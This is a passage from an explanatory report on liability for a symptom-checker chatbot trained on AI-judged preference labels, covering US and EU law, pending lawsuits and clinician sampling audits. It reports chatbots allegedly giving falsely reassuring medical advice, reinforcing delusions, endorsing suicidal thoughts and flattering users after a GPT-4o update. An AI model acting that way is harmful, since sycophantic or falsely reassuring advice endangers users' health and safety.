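| Publisher of the pairs | A model supplied every label | A sample of the emergency pairs | Every warranty, including freedom from errors |
| Start-up that tuned the model | No clinician had read the pairs | The pairs, and the model's advice before and after training | Depends on its contract with the app company |
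| Company that offers the app | People ask it about urgent symptoms | The app's answers, and the start-up's records | Medical advice, and damages above a small sum |
| Clinic | What the app company told it | The company's evidence, and a few test questions | Little, since its professional duties remain |
| User | A machine wrote the answer | A nurse line or the emergency number | Nothing |

The start-up had the best chance of catching the error, because it had the preference pairs and could compare the model's advice before and after training. The app company may never have seen the pairs, but it could have tested the model with a question about jaw pain.

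### What the terms and licences disclaim

In its December 2024 terms of use for individuals, OpenAI tells users not to rely on output as a substitute for professional advice, requires them to evaluate output, "including using human review as appropriate", and caps its liability at the greater of $100 or the past year's fees. Under its business terms, customers must also judge whether output is accurate enough for their purpose. A start-up that bought labels from a judge model on such terms and trained on them without reviewing them would struggle to blame the model's maker. It may also have breached a common ban on using output to develop competing models.

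Many data set publishers use the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, under which they give no warranty about "the presence or absence of errors, whether or not known or discoverable". This is a fair condition for a research group that gives its work away, but it means that anyone who trains on the set takes on the risk of all 400 wrong labels.

The man didn't agree to either document, so neither takes away his claim. They mostly determine whether a company that pays him can recover the money from its suppliers. He accepted the app's own terms, but US courts rarely let a seller use such terms to avoid strict liability for a consumer's physical injury. The terms may still help the company argue that he was warned.

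A company's terms of use can also seem inconsistent with what it sells. OpenAI changed its usage policies on October 29, 2025. According to the complaint in a current case, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), the new version prohibited people from using ChatGPT for personalised medical advice unless a licensed professional was involved. Ten weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers questions about a user's own medical records.

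### Negligence

To win a negligence claim in the United States, an injured person must show that a company owed them a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, and that this caused the injury.

Companies often argue that they had no duty because they couldn't foresee the harm. In a Florida suit over a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is much weaker for a symptom app, because the company invites people to describe their symptoms and can expect that some of them will be having heart attacks.

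American courts sometimes assess reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A clinician who takes two minutes a pair and charges $150 an hour could review the 500 heart-attack pairs for about $2,500. If one missed heart attack causes a loss of $1 million, the review is worth its cost when it has more than a 1 in 400 chance of preventing one, and by this test the start-up looks careless.

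The start-up would answer that nobody knew in advance which 500 pairs to read. Reading all 100,000 would cost about $500,000, so the review would be worth the money only if it had a better than even chance of preventing such a loss. This is a good defense for not reading everything, but it is weaker for emergencies, because any clinician asked which topics to check first would name chest pain and its less typical forms.

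The start-up could also argue that other developers train on labels no person has read. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but courts can find a whole industry careless. Judge Learned Hand did so in 1932, in a case about tugboats that had no radios to receive storm warnings even though radios were inexpensive.

A company's published statements about its own risks can be used against it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* notes that Winters relies on OpenAI's system card, a public document about a model's abilities and risks, to show that the company knew of the dangers before he was injured. A data set's description could be used the same way, because a publisher's statement that no clinician reviewed the labels gives notice to everyone who downloads the set.

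A claim against the clinic would depend on ordinary professional standards. Recommending an app for booking and general information is easy to defend. If the clinic told patients to use the app to decide whether they needed urgent care, a court would probably ask what evidence the clinic had seen.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

In a product liability claim, the man would not have to prove carelessness, because the manufacturer of a defective product can be liable however careful it was. But the claim works only if the app counts as a product.

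US law is unsettled on who is liable when a chatbot's health advice causes harm. In 1991, a federal appeals court in California considered the case of two people who needed liver transplants after consulting an encyclopedia and eating wild mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. A chatbot company would want a judge to treat its chatbot's advice about indigestion the same way, but the court also suggested that software that fails to work as intended might be a product.

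The ruling that has helped claimants most came in May 2025. A 14-year-old user of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, had killed himself, and his mother sued. Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reports that the court refused an immediate appeal that July. The parties later agreed to settle. The decision is an early ruling by one trial judge and doesn't bind other courts.

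The labels could help the man argue that his claim is about the model's design rather than the ideas it expressed. One wrong sentence about indigestion looks like content, as in the mushroom book, but the decision to train on labels that no clinician had read looks like a design choice, and it affected everyone who described similar symptoms.

In California, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states require the claimant to describe a reasonable alternative design. For a health advice model, the claimant could propose the same model with clinician-checked labels for emergencies, which costs little more and could be tested.

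### The pending cases

Most chatbot suits so far concern mental health. California's state courts are handling twelve of them together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg declined to halt a related federal case in favour of the state proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His decision concerned which court should act first and did not address whether ChatGPT is a product.

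Suits about physical health are newer:

- Scott Winters, a pastor in his fifties, sued in July 2026 over a near-fatal pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the lung's arteries by blood clots.
- In Turner-Scott v. OpenAI, a family blames ChatGPT's dosing advice for a fatal overdose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that they also want a court to make OpenAI pause its healthcare products.
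- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule by which she reduced her anti-seizure drug before she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

No court appears to have decided whether any of these allegations are true.

Winters's case is the closest to the invented one. He had spent weeks in a recliner with dizzy spells, and ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had assured him that this was the right way to recover. Hours before the embolism, he told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin. According to the complaint, ChatGPT called it "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his bowel and pelvic trouble. His lawyers say the tenderness was the start of the embolism. According to CBS News's summary, OpenAI replied that the chatbot isn't intended to replace medical professionals.

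His lawyers list the design defects as a humanlike manner, sycophancy, stored memory, features that prolong conversations and limits on how much of a conversation the model can take into account. They don't include training labels, and could hardly do so, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed who or what labelled the data. They also argue that a safer design was available, because ChatGPT already cut off requests for copyrighted text and could have done the same in a medical crisis.

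The lawyers also cite the triage test in which ChatGPT Health missed about half of the emergencies. OpenAI can respond that the test covered a different product from the one Winters used, that most of the missed cases involved asthma patients, and that physicians disagree about how urgent those cases were.

### Proving causation

The man with chest pressure has to prove that the company's conduct led to the answer he received, and that the answer led to his injury.

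Suppose experts retrain the model with the 400 labels corrected, and the share of users with his symptoms who get the reassuring answer falls from 17% to 5%. About 12 in every 17 reassuring answers, or 71%, would then be due to the wrong labels. Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, so 71% would be enough if the court accepts this kind of statistical evidence. If the share had fallen only to 9%, the figure would be 47%, which would not be enough. To meet this standard, the wrong labels must have more than doubled the rate of bad answers.

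He may not need this proof to sue the app company, though. If he shows that the app gives dangerously reassuring answers to people with heart symptoms, the app is arguably defective whatever the reason. He needs the labels mainly to sue the start-up, the publisher or the maker of the judge model, or to show that someone was careless.

For the second link, a cardiologist would have to testify that treatment before midnight would probably have saved much of the man's heart muscle. The man would also have to persuade a jury that he would have gone to hospital if the app had told him to.

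Winters will find this link harder to prove. ArentFox Schiff writes that his doctors blamed immobility from following the chatbot's advice, but according to the complaint, they attributed the embolism to immobility and his lawyers made the connection to ChatGPT. The doctors also thought that smaller clots might have caused some of his earlier symptoms. If so, the clots may have formed before much of the advice to rest, although the advice would still have delayed their discovery. People at his church had urged him to go to hospital, so OpenAI can argue that he shares the fault.

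### The European Union's new rules

The man would have an easier case in the EU. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for death and injury from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, add that this includes AI systems, even those used through the cloud.

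Each country has to write the directive into its own law, and some are late. By 4 December, the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Products already on sale stay under the old rules, so courts will have to decide when a new version of a chatbot that changes every few months counts as a new product.

#### Software and information

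One serious obstacle is that the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states in its recitals that information is not a product, giving e-books and media files as examples. The EU's top court had taken this view in 2021, in a case where an Austrian newspaper's health column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

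The app company will argue that "it can wait until morning" is the same kind of information as the columnist's advice. The man will argue that the columnist wrote one wrong number, whereas the app's software generated an answer to his own symptoms. His argument seems better, because the directive's recitals list AI systems as products and state that software can cause damage when it runs. No court has yet had to decide this point under the new directive.

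#### Which companies he can reach

Anyone who sells a product under their own name counts as its manufacturer, so the app company is liable even if it wrote none of the software. The start-up is liable too if its model is a defective component. The man can claim the full amount from either.

The other two companies probably aren't liable under the directive. The judge labelled the pairs, but it isn't a part of the app. The data set looks more like information than software, and even if it counts as software, the directive exempts free software supplied outside a business. The app company may also have agreed by contract not to recover money from the start-up, which the directive allows if the start-up is small. The app company would then bear the whole loss.

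The company can't use the app's terms to exclude or limit its liability to the man, because the directive forbids manufacturers to do so by contract. The terms may still affect how much safety he was entitled to expect, since courts must consider how a company presents its product. Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes asking a symptom app about chest pressure.

#### Disclosure and presumptions

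If the man presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. A proportionate order might cover the 500 heart-attack pairs and the judge model's instructions instead of the whole training set.

A court must presume that the product was defective in three situations:

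- The company doesn't disclose evidence that it should.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The last of these may not help him much, because the app worked as usual and gave a fluent answer, and a company could find a physician to call that answer defensible.

Another presumption fits his case better. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and he shows that a defect or its causal link to his injury is likely, the court must presume that defect or link. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to establish this difficulty. The company can rebut each presumption.

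It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be hard to use for the 400 labels, since a clinician who read the pairs would have seen the problem in an afternoon or two. It might work for a trait passed on through harmless-looking data, because no one could find the trait by reading the data.

#### The withdrawn directive on AI liability

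In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on someone's fault. It would have made evidence about high-risk AI easier to obtain and a company's fault easier to link to a system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for the directive's return in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

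One Green member compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. For physical injuries, the Product Liability Directive already treats AI much like the charger. The withdrawal matters more for claims against those who didn't make the product, such as the clinic. For those claims, the man would depend on ordinary national fault rules. Brando Benifei, a socialist member, discussed this gap in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), along with the difficulty of assigning responsibility across the companies that build one system.

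### How missing records affect each side

Missing provenance hurts both the man and the companies, but in different ways.

| Missing record | Difficulty for the injured user | Difficulty for the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Source of each label | He can't tell which supplier to sue | The app company can't pass the loss to the supplier at fault |
| Judge's instructions and scores | He can't show that there were warning signs | They can't show that the instructions were sensible |
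| Exact model version | He can't rerun his question | They can't show that their safety tests apply to it |
| Clinicians' checks | He can't show what the company overlooked | They can't prove that anyone checked |

Missing records usually hurt the user more than the developer in a US negligence case, because the user has the burden of proof. US courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they don't generally require it to create records beforehand, and a developer that never logged its judge model's instructions hasn't destroyed any. In a California design defect case, missing records can hurt the manufacturer more, because it has to justify the design and will want records to do so.

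The EU directive has a similar weakness. Courts can order a company to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so a company that kept no records hasn't clearly refused to disclose anything. But the lack of records makes the claimant's case harder to prove, which makes the presumption for complex cases easier to obtain. If a safety law required the records, failing to keep them might itself create a presumption of defect.

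The directive gives claimants three years to sue once they know about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, with a general limit of ten years. A cautious developer would therefore keep its labels for at least a decade after it stops selling the model. Storing 100,000 pairs of short answers costs almost nothing. But good records can also show that the company knew about a fault, so its lawyers may prefer not to have them. Records of a clinicians' audit carry the same risk, although they are also among the best evidence that the company took care.

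### Duties that need no lawsuit

Some duties apply before anyone is hurt. If the app is a medical device in the United States, its manufacturer must follow the FDA's quality system rule, which has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. The manufacturer must choose suppliers by their ability to meet its requirements, check what they deliver, and keep records of both, with more effort where the risk is greater. Where appropriate, it must also get suppliers to agree in writing to report changes.

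These rules fit a tuned model bought from a start-up well, but it's less clear how they apply to a free data set, whose publisher has no contract with anybody and may not answer questions. A careful manufacturer would treat the set as unverified material and inspect it. Hall Render advises companies that use other firms' models to seek audit rights, notice of updates and control over versions. A small company may not get such terms from a large AI provider, but it remains responsible for its device.

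Article 25 of the EU's AI Act divides duties among the companies behind a high-risk system. A company that puts its name on such a system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties. Suppliers of models, tools and components must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. This could oblige the start-up to describe how it got its labels. But the requirement exempts most free and open-source components other than general-purpose models, so it may not cover the data set. The requirement won't apply to medical devices before August 2028.

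Consumer protection law covers chatbots whether or not they are medical devices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If the app company advertised "physician-verified" advice when physicians had only written a rubric, the FTC could act without showing that a user was injured.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Nothing public suggests that the FTC has asked about preference labels, though questions about safeguards could lead to them.

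Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of their claims resemble earlier state claims against Meta over teenagers' use of social media, so they don't bear directly on medical training data.

### When nobody made the judgment

All these rules assume that someone is responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned that assumption for machines that learn. We normally hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. The maker of a learning machine can't fully predict what it will do, so Matthias argued that the maker can't fairly be blamed for everything it does.

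Fully synthetic data seems to widen this gap. We can ask a clinician why they wrongly marked the antacid answer as better, but if an AI judge marked it that way, nobody held the mistaken belief that the man could wait. Each party can describe its own part as reasonable. The judge's maker didn't know about the data set, the publisher warned people about errors, and the start-up relied on a judge whose overall accuracy was 99.6%.

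The start-up's managers can't defend themselves by saying that nobody knew about the 400 labels, just as a food company that stops inspecting its meat can't defend itself by saying that no employee knew about the bad batch. The managers chose to train on labels nobody had read. To be responsible for that choice, they needed to know only that AI judges make systematic errors, that some pairs concerned emergencies, and that no clinician would see them.

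This reply is convincing where a modest review would have found the error. It is less convincing where review would probably have missed the error, or where competent physicians disagree about the right label. In those cases a company may owe compensation without deserving much blame, which is partly why strict liability exists. The division of work among several companies is a more practical problem than the gap Matthias described. It can leave an injured person with several defendants who blame one another, which is a good reason to let the user claim in full from the company that offers the app.

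### A clinician who signs off the data

Requiring a named clinical lead to approve the training data could make the decision visible. England's DCB0129 standard already requires manufacturers of health IT systems to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who approves the assessment of the system's risks. A similar rule for preference data would make it one person's job to ask who had read the pairs on chest pain.

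A lead with the power to stop a release could make a difference. Before the GPT-4o update that flattered users, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt something was off, but the company released it anyway. If the release had required a signature, someone would have had to overrule or persuade the testers on the record.

The main difficulty is that the lead can't realistically read all 100,000 pairs. The signature can therefore mean only that the lead approves of how the company made and checked them. Patients and hospitals might easily take it to mean that each label is right.

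The clinical lead could also be blamed for decisions that others made. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A company that gives its lead two days and no budget, then produces the lead's signature in court, protects itself by shifting blame to the clinician. A single clinician also brings personal habits of practice to the work, as the doctors who taught Watson for Oncology did.

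The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the large-scale risks of general-purpose models, but its division of roles would also help here. The code separates the roles of owning a risk, monitoring it, providing independent assurance and overseeing the whole. It also requires companies to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. Under a similar arrangement, a product manager would own the risk of wrong labels, the clinical lead would provide assurance, and the board would have to answer for overruling the lead.

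Requiring the lead to sign off seems worthwhile for emergency topics and drug doses, as long as the company stays fully liable. The lead should state how many preference pairs clinicians read, how they chose them, what they found and what the company then changed. If clinicians read no pairs and reviewed only the judge model's instructions, the lead should say so.

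## How a sampling audit by clinicians would work

A clinical lead who has to report which pairs clinicians read needs a method for choosing them. In a sampling audit, clinicians review part of a data set to estimate the error rate of the whole. Factories have checked goods this way for about a century, and most of the arithmetic also applies to preference pairs. It shows that a random sample of a few hundred pairs could easily miss the dangerous labels in the 100,000-pair example.

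### What counts as an error

The developer has to define an error before the clinicians start reading, or each will apply a different rule. Most simply, a label is wrong if the clinicians, after settling any disagreement, prefer the other answer. But this definition misses pairs in which neither answer is safe. Suppose both replies about the seven-week-old suggest paracetamol and a call to the doctor in three days, and one is better written. A label favoring the better-written reply is arguably right, but it still trains the model to favor a dangerous answer.

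The reviewer instructions in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) let reviewers mark a "tie" when both answers are good and "both fail" when neither is usable, instead of always choosing A or B. They also treat invented studies and statistics as critical errors, which typically outweigh an answer's other qualities. Both ideas suit a medical audit, although the instructions aren't medical.

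Clinicians should also rate harm separately from preference, because even experts often prefer an answer for reasons other than safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose the better of two answers and also scored both. In 46.0% of votes, the clinician had scored the chosen answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one, and in 4.0% had scored it lower. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Many of the equal scores are no cause for concern, since two safe answers should score the same. But a clinician's vote alone doesn't show whether the rejected answer was unsafe or lost for some other reason.

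Clinicians could record on an audit form which answer is better, whether following either one could hurt the patient, and how badly. An error would be critical if the answer labeled as better in the synthetic data could lead to death, lasting injury or a delay in emergency care, such as advice to take an antacid for a probable heart attack. Labeling the less warmly worded of two correct answers as better would be a minor error.

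### What a random sample can show

If a share p of all labels is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen pairs contain no wrong label is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. So if clinicians find no errors in 300 pairs, they can say with 95% confidence that under 1% of all labels are wrong. If they find none in 3,000, they can say under 0.1%. The size of the data set hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

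Small checks support much weaker claims. *StethoLM* (2026) describes a model that interprets heart and lung sounds, for which one clinically trained author reviewed ten machine-written examples of each task type. Even if all ten were free of errors, the error rate for that task type could still be as high as 26%. For *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), four physicians reviewed three sampled question-and-answer pairs per prompt template before the developers generated the rest. Finding no errors in three pairs would rule out only error rates above 63%. Such a small check can still be worth doing, because a badly written template tends to produce mostly bad pairs.

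When clinicians do find errors, the developer will want to know how precise the estimated rate is. Cochran's formula gives the sample size:

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

In this formula, p is the expected error rate and d is the acceptable margin of error. Estimating a rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 384 pairs, and narrowing the margin to 1 point takes about 3,460. *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024) used the formula to set a sample size of 337 user messages for checking how well GPT-4 separated medical questions from others.

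Both formulas concern the average over the whole set. In the 100,000-pair example, a random sample of 300 would contain an average of 1.2 of the 400 wrong heart-attack labels and would have a 30% chance of containing none. If it contained one, the reviewers would probably take it for a stray mistake. They would need to review about 1,600 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least three.

If clinicians found no errors in a sample of 300, they could correctly conclude that the overall error rate was under 1%, since it is 0.4%. But they would still have missed the errors that affect the woman with nausea and jaw pain. China's required inspection of 4,000 items has the same weakness.

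### Sampling by topic

Stratified sampling divides the set into subgroups, called strata, and samples each one separately. If clinicians read 60 of the 500 heart-attack pairs, they would find about 48 wrong labels, too many to attribute to chance.

The table compares several plans, assuming an auditor spends ten minutes on each pair. That is five times the reading time assumed earlier for a plain label, because the auditor also has to check doses, rate the harm and write down a reason.

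| Plan | Pairs read | Hours for two readers | Wrong heart-attack labels in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 300 | 100 | About one, with a 30% chance of none |
| Larger random sample | 3,000 | 1,000 | About 12 |
| Five pairs from each of 100 topics | 500 | 167 | About four, all on one topic |
| Heart-attack pairs only | 60 | 20 | About 48 |
| Whole set | 100,000 | 33,300 | All 400 |

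At $150 an hour, reviewing the 60 heart-attack pairs would cost $3,000, and reviewing the random sample of 300 would cost $15,000. Having even a single reader review the whole set would take about 16,700 hours and cost $2.5 million.

Errors seem to cluster. In the data that Elhassan and colleagues analysed, clinicians found a serious fault in 89.9% of answers about heart tracings and 38.2% of those about pathology, but in only 0.5% of those about endocrinology. These faults were in answers, not labels, and the tracings were images, which the models read badly. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) gives an example from synthetic text. GPT-4 had to insert a specified type of error into each report, and two readers checked 198 of the results. They found that it had done so correctly in 95% of the reports meant to confuse left and right,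 but in only 57% of one group meant to misstate how a finding had changed, a difference that an average would have hidden.

To get an overall error rate from a stratified sample, the auditor weights each stratum by its share of the whole set:

overall error rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

Each W is a stratum's share of all pairs, and each p is the error rate found in that stratum. The heart-attack pairs contribute 0.005 × 0.8, or 0.4%, to the overall error rate. Suppose clinicians also read 300 pairs on other topics and found nothing wrong. Dividing the 48 errors by all 360 pairs read would give an error rate of 13%, more than thirty times the weighted estimate of 0.4%.

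### Rules for accepting a batch

In acceptance sampling, an inspector takes a random sample from a batch of goods and accepts the batch if the number of defects stays within a limit. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed much of the theory in the 1920s, and the method became common during the Second World War. The US military's tables, MIL-STD-105, spread well beyond defence before they were cancelled in 1995. Their international successor is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), now in its third edition.

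ISO organises its plans by acceptance quality limit, the highest average percentage of defects the buyer will tolerate. Its switching rules tighten inspection when quality falls and relax it after a run of good batches. The table shows how three simple plans would apply to batches of preference pairs. These plans aren't from ISO's tables, and each has about a 5% chance of accepting a batch with 1% wrong labels.

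| Pairs read | Errors allowed | Chance of accepting a batch with 0.1% wrong labels | Chance of accepting the batch with 400 wrong heart-attack labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 74% | 30% |
| 475 | 1 | 92% | 43% |
| 775 | 3 | 99% | 62% |

The plan that requires reading the fewest pairs rejects about a quarter of very good batches. Reading more pairs and tolerating a few errors is fairer to the developer, but it also makes the heart-attack batch more likely to pass, because its 0.4% error rate is below the 1% limit. Factory plans count defects regardless of where they occur, so for preference data it is safer to treat each emergency topic as a separate batch and allow no critical errors in its sample. Sixty pairs without a critical error would then support a claim that the rate of such errors for that topic is under 5%.

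ISO's main standard is for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process. A developer who labels 10,000 new pairs every month with the same judge and prompt has such a series, and could reduce inspection after several good months. A new judge or a rewritten prompt amounts to a new process, so inspection should start again at the normal level. A data set downloaded once is an isolated batch. ISO (2020) has a companion standard for isolated batches, based on a limiting quality, which is a defect level at which the plan should seldom accept a batch.

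### Two blind readings

Two clinicians read each sampled pair of answers without seeing the AI judge's label, its explanation or the other clinician's verdict. Clinicians who see the judge's label may lean towards it, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is. Software also shuffles the order of the answers and hides which model wrote them.

In published checks, clinicians often see a proposed answer before giving their own. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), pairs of physicians who couldn't see each other's work agreed on 84.7% of labels for errors in medical reasoning, but both had seen the same machine-proposed labels, which could have raised their agreement. For *LiveClin* (2026), one physician labelled each exam case and another inspected the result, and they settled 91.4% of cases in the first round. Because the inspector started from a colleague's answer, this figure doesn't show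 how often two physicians would reach the same answer independently.

Readers also need practice. Nazar, Nazar and colleagues (2025), in *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, recommend training reviewers, running a trial round and rewriting unclear instructions before scoring begins. In *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), agreement among three doctors rose from 0.58 to 0.84 after they received personal feedback on systematic mistakes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement on 113 new questions was 0.75.

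When the two readers disagree, a third clinician decides, preferably a specialist in the topic. If the pair is still contested, the auditor should record it as contested rather than force a choice, and report such pairs separately from errors. If readers disagreed on a quarter of 300 pairs, the third reading would add about 12 hours. The log should keep the original verdicts, because a pair that needed a third reader is weaker evidence against the AI judge than one where both readers chose the answer the judge rejected.

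### Correcting for readers' mistakes

Clinicians miss some wrong labels and object to some correct ones. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, devised in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, can correct an audit for both kinds of mistake. It needs the readers' sensitivity, the share of wrong labels they catch, and their specificity, the share of correct labels they leave alone:

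true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose clinicians flag 36 of 300 sampled labels, or 12%, and that they catch 80% of wrong labels and leave 95% of correct ones unflagged. Correcting for the clinicians' mistakes gives an estimated error rate of (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%, instead of the 12% the developer would otherwise have reported.

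To measure sensitivity and specificity, the auditor can mix in pairs for which a specialist panel has already decided the right answer. These known pairs add cost and uncertainty. If the auditor used 100 with wrong labels and 100 with correct ones, the method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 16% around the estimate of 9.3%. The known pairs may also be easier than the audited ones, which would make the readers seem more reliable than they are.

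The correction works badly when errors are rare. Readers with 95% specificity would wrongly flag about 15 of 300 correct labels. If they flagged only 12, the formula would give a negative error rate. Claims such as "under 0.1%" therefore depend on readers who almost never raise false alarms, or on a third clinician who overturns nearly all of them. Missed errors also weaken the rule of three. If readers catch 80% of wrong labels, 300 pairs with no flagged errors support only a claim that the error rate is under 1.25%, instead of under 1%.

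### Adding a second AI checker

Prediction-powered inference combines machine verdicts on every pair with clinicians' verdicts on a few. The original AI judge can't supply the machine verdicts in an audit of its own labels, because it would approve nearly all of them. The developer needs a second model that looks for wrong labels. The estimate is then:

error rate = (share the checker flags in the unread pairs) − (average of checker's verdict minus clinicians' verdict in the sample)

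A verdict is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose the checker flags 8% of the labels on pairs that clinicians haven't read. In a random sample of 500 pairs, it flags 38 labels as wrong (7.6%), while the clinicians find 50 (10%). The checker's rate is 2.4 points too low in the sample, so the estimated share of wrong labels is 8% + 2.4%, or 10.4%.

Combining the checker's verdicts with the clinicians' can make the estimate more precise. If the two disagree on 20 of the 500 pairs, the margin of error is about 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 points from the clinicians' verdicts alone. Without the checker, clinicians would have to read about 1,130 pairs to reach the smaller margin. If the checker is poor, the combined estimate can be less precise than one based only on the clinicians' verdicts. A variant called PPI++ avoids this by giving the checker's verdicts less weight when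 they predict the clinicians' poorly.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods for cases where a few human labels serve as the truth and an AI judge labels the rest. They proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Both can still be useful in the same audit, because prediction-powered inference treats the clinicians' labels as correct and does not adjust for their mistakes.

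A checker may make the same mistake as the judge and pass all 400 wrong heart-attack labels. The method would still estimate the overall error rate properly, because the clinicians' sample is random. But only two or three of the 500 sampled pairs would be about heart attacks, too few to show that the errors were concentrated there. A developer can run the same calculation within each stratum, as long as clinicians have read enough pairs from it.

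### Accepting, relabelling or discarding

If clinicians check 60 of 500 heart-attack pairs and find 48 wrong labels, the same error rate would mean about 352 wrong labels among the other 440. Correcting only the 48 would leave those in place, and the model would still learn mostly from wrong labels. Reversing all 500 labels would be quick, but it would also make about 100 correct labels wrong.

Two clinicians could read the remaining 440 pairs in about 147 hours, for roughly $22,000. It would be cheaper to add an item to the AI judge's rubric stating that these symptoms need an ambulance, relabel the topic, and then audit 60 new pairs. The sample has to be new because a prompt rewritten to fit the first 60 will do well on them. Deletion worked less well than correction in the experiments on bad medical advice, but discarding a pair makes sense when both answers are unsafe or the question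 is nonsense.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) shows how a small amount of clinician time can help audit a set of labels. The team examined MedCalc-Bench, a set of patient notes with medical risk scores that GPT-4 had helped to compute. They had a newer model recalculate each score five times without access to the original, and estimated that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were wrong or impossible to compute. Physicians then worked out the scores for 50 of the most disputed cases, mostly without seeing either label. They agreed with the new labels 74% of the time and with the originals 20% of the time.

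That 20% describes only the disputed cases, not the accuracy of the whole set. The physicians checked corrections that a machine had made to the labels. A small model trained by reinforcement learning on the new labels scored 51.9% on the physicians' 50 cases, compared with 38.4% for one trained on the old labels. On related medical tests the advantage was only about one point. These labels are numbers that a model can recalculate from a published rule, but it is harder to recompute how urgently to advise a frightened patient.

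### Error rates from published audits

The closest thing to an audit of a large medical preference set comes from *UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), whose GPT-4 labels supplied the medical part of Aloe's training. Biomedical experts reviewed 1,000 pairs, confirming GPT-4's choice in 614 and reversing it in 163. The team dropped the other 223 because the reviewers disagreed, both answers were wrong or the question was faulty. GPT-4 had mislabeled 21% of the 777 remaining pairs.

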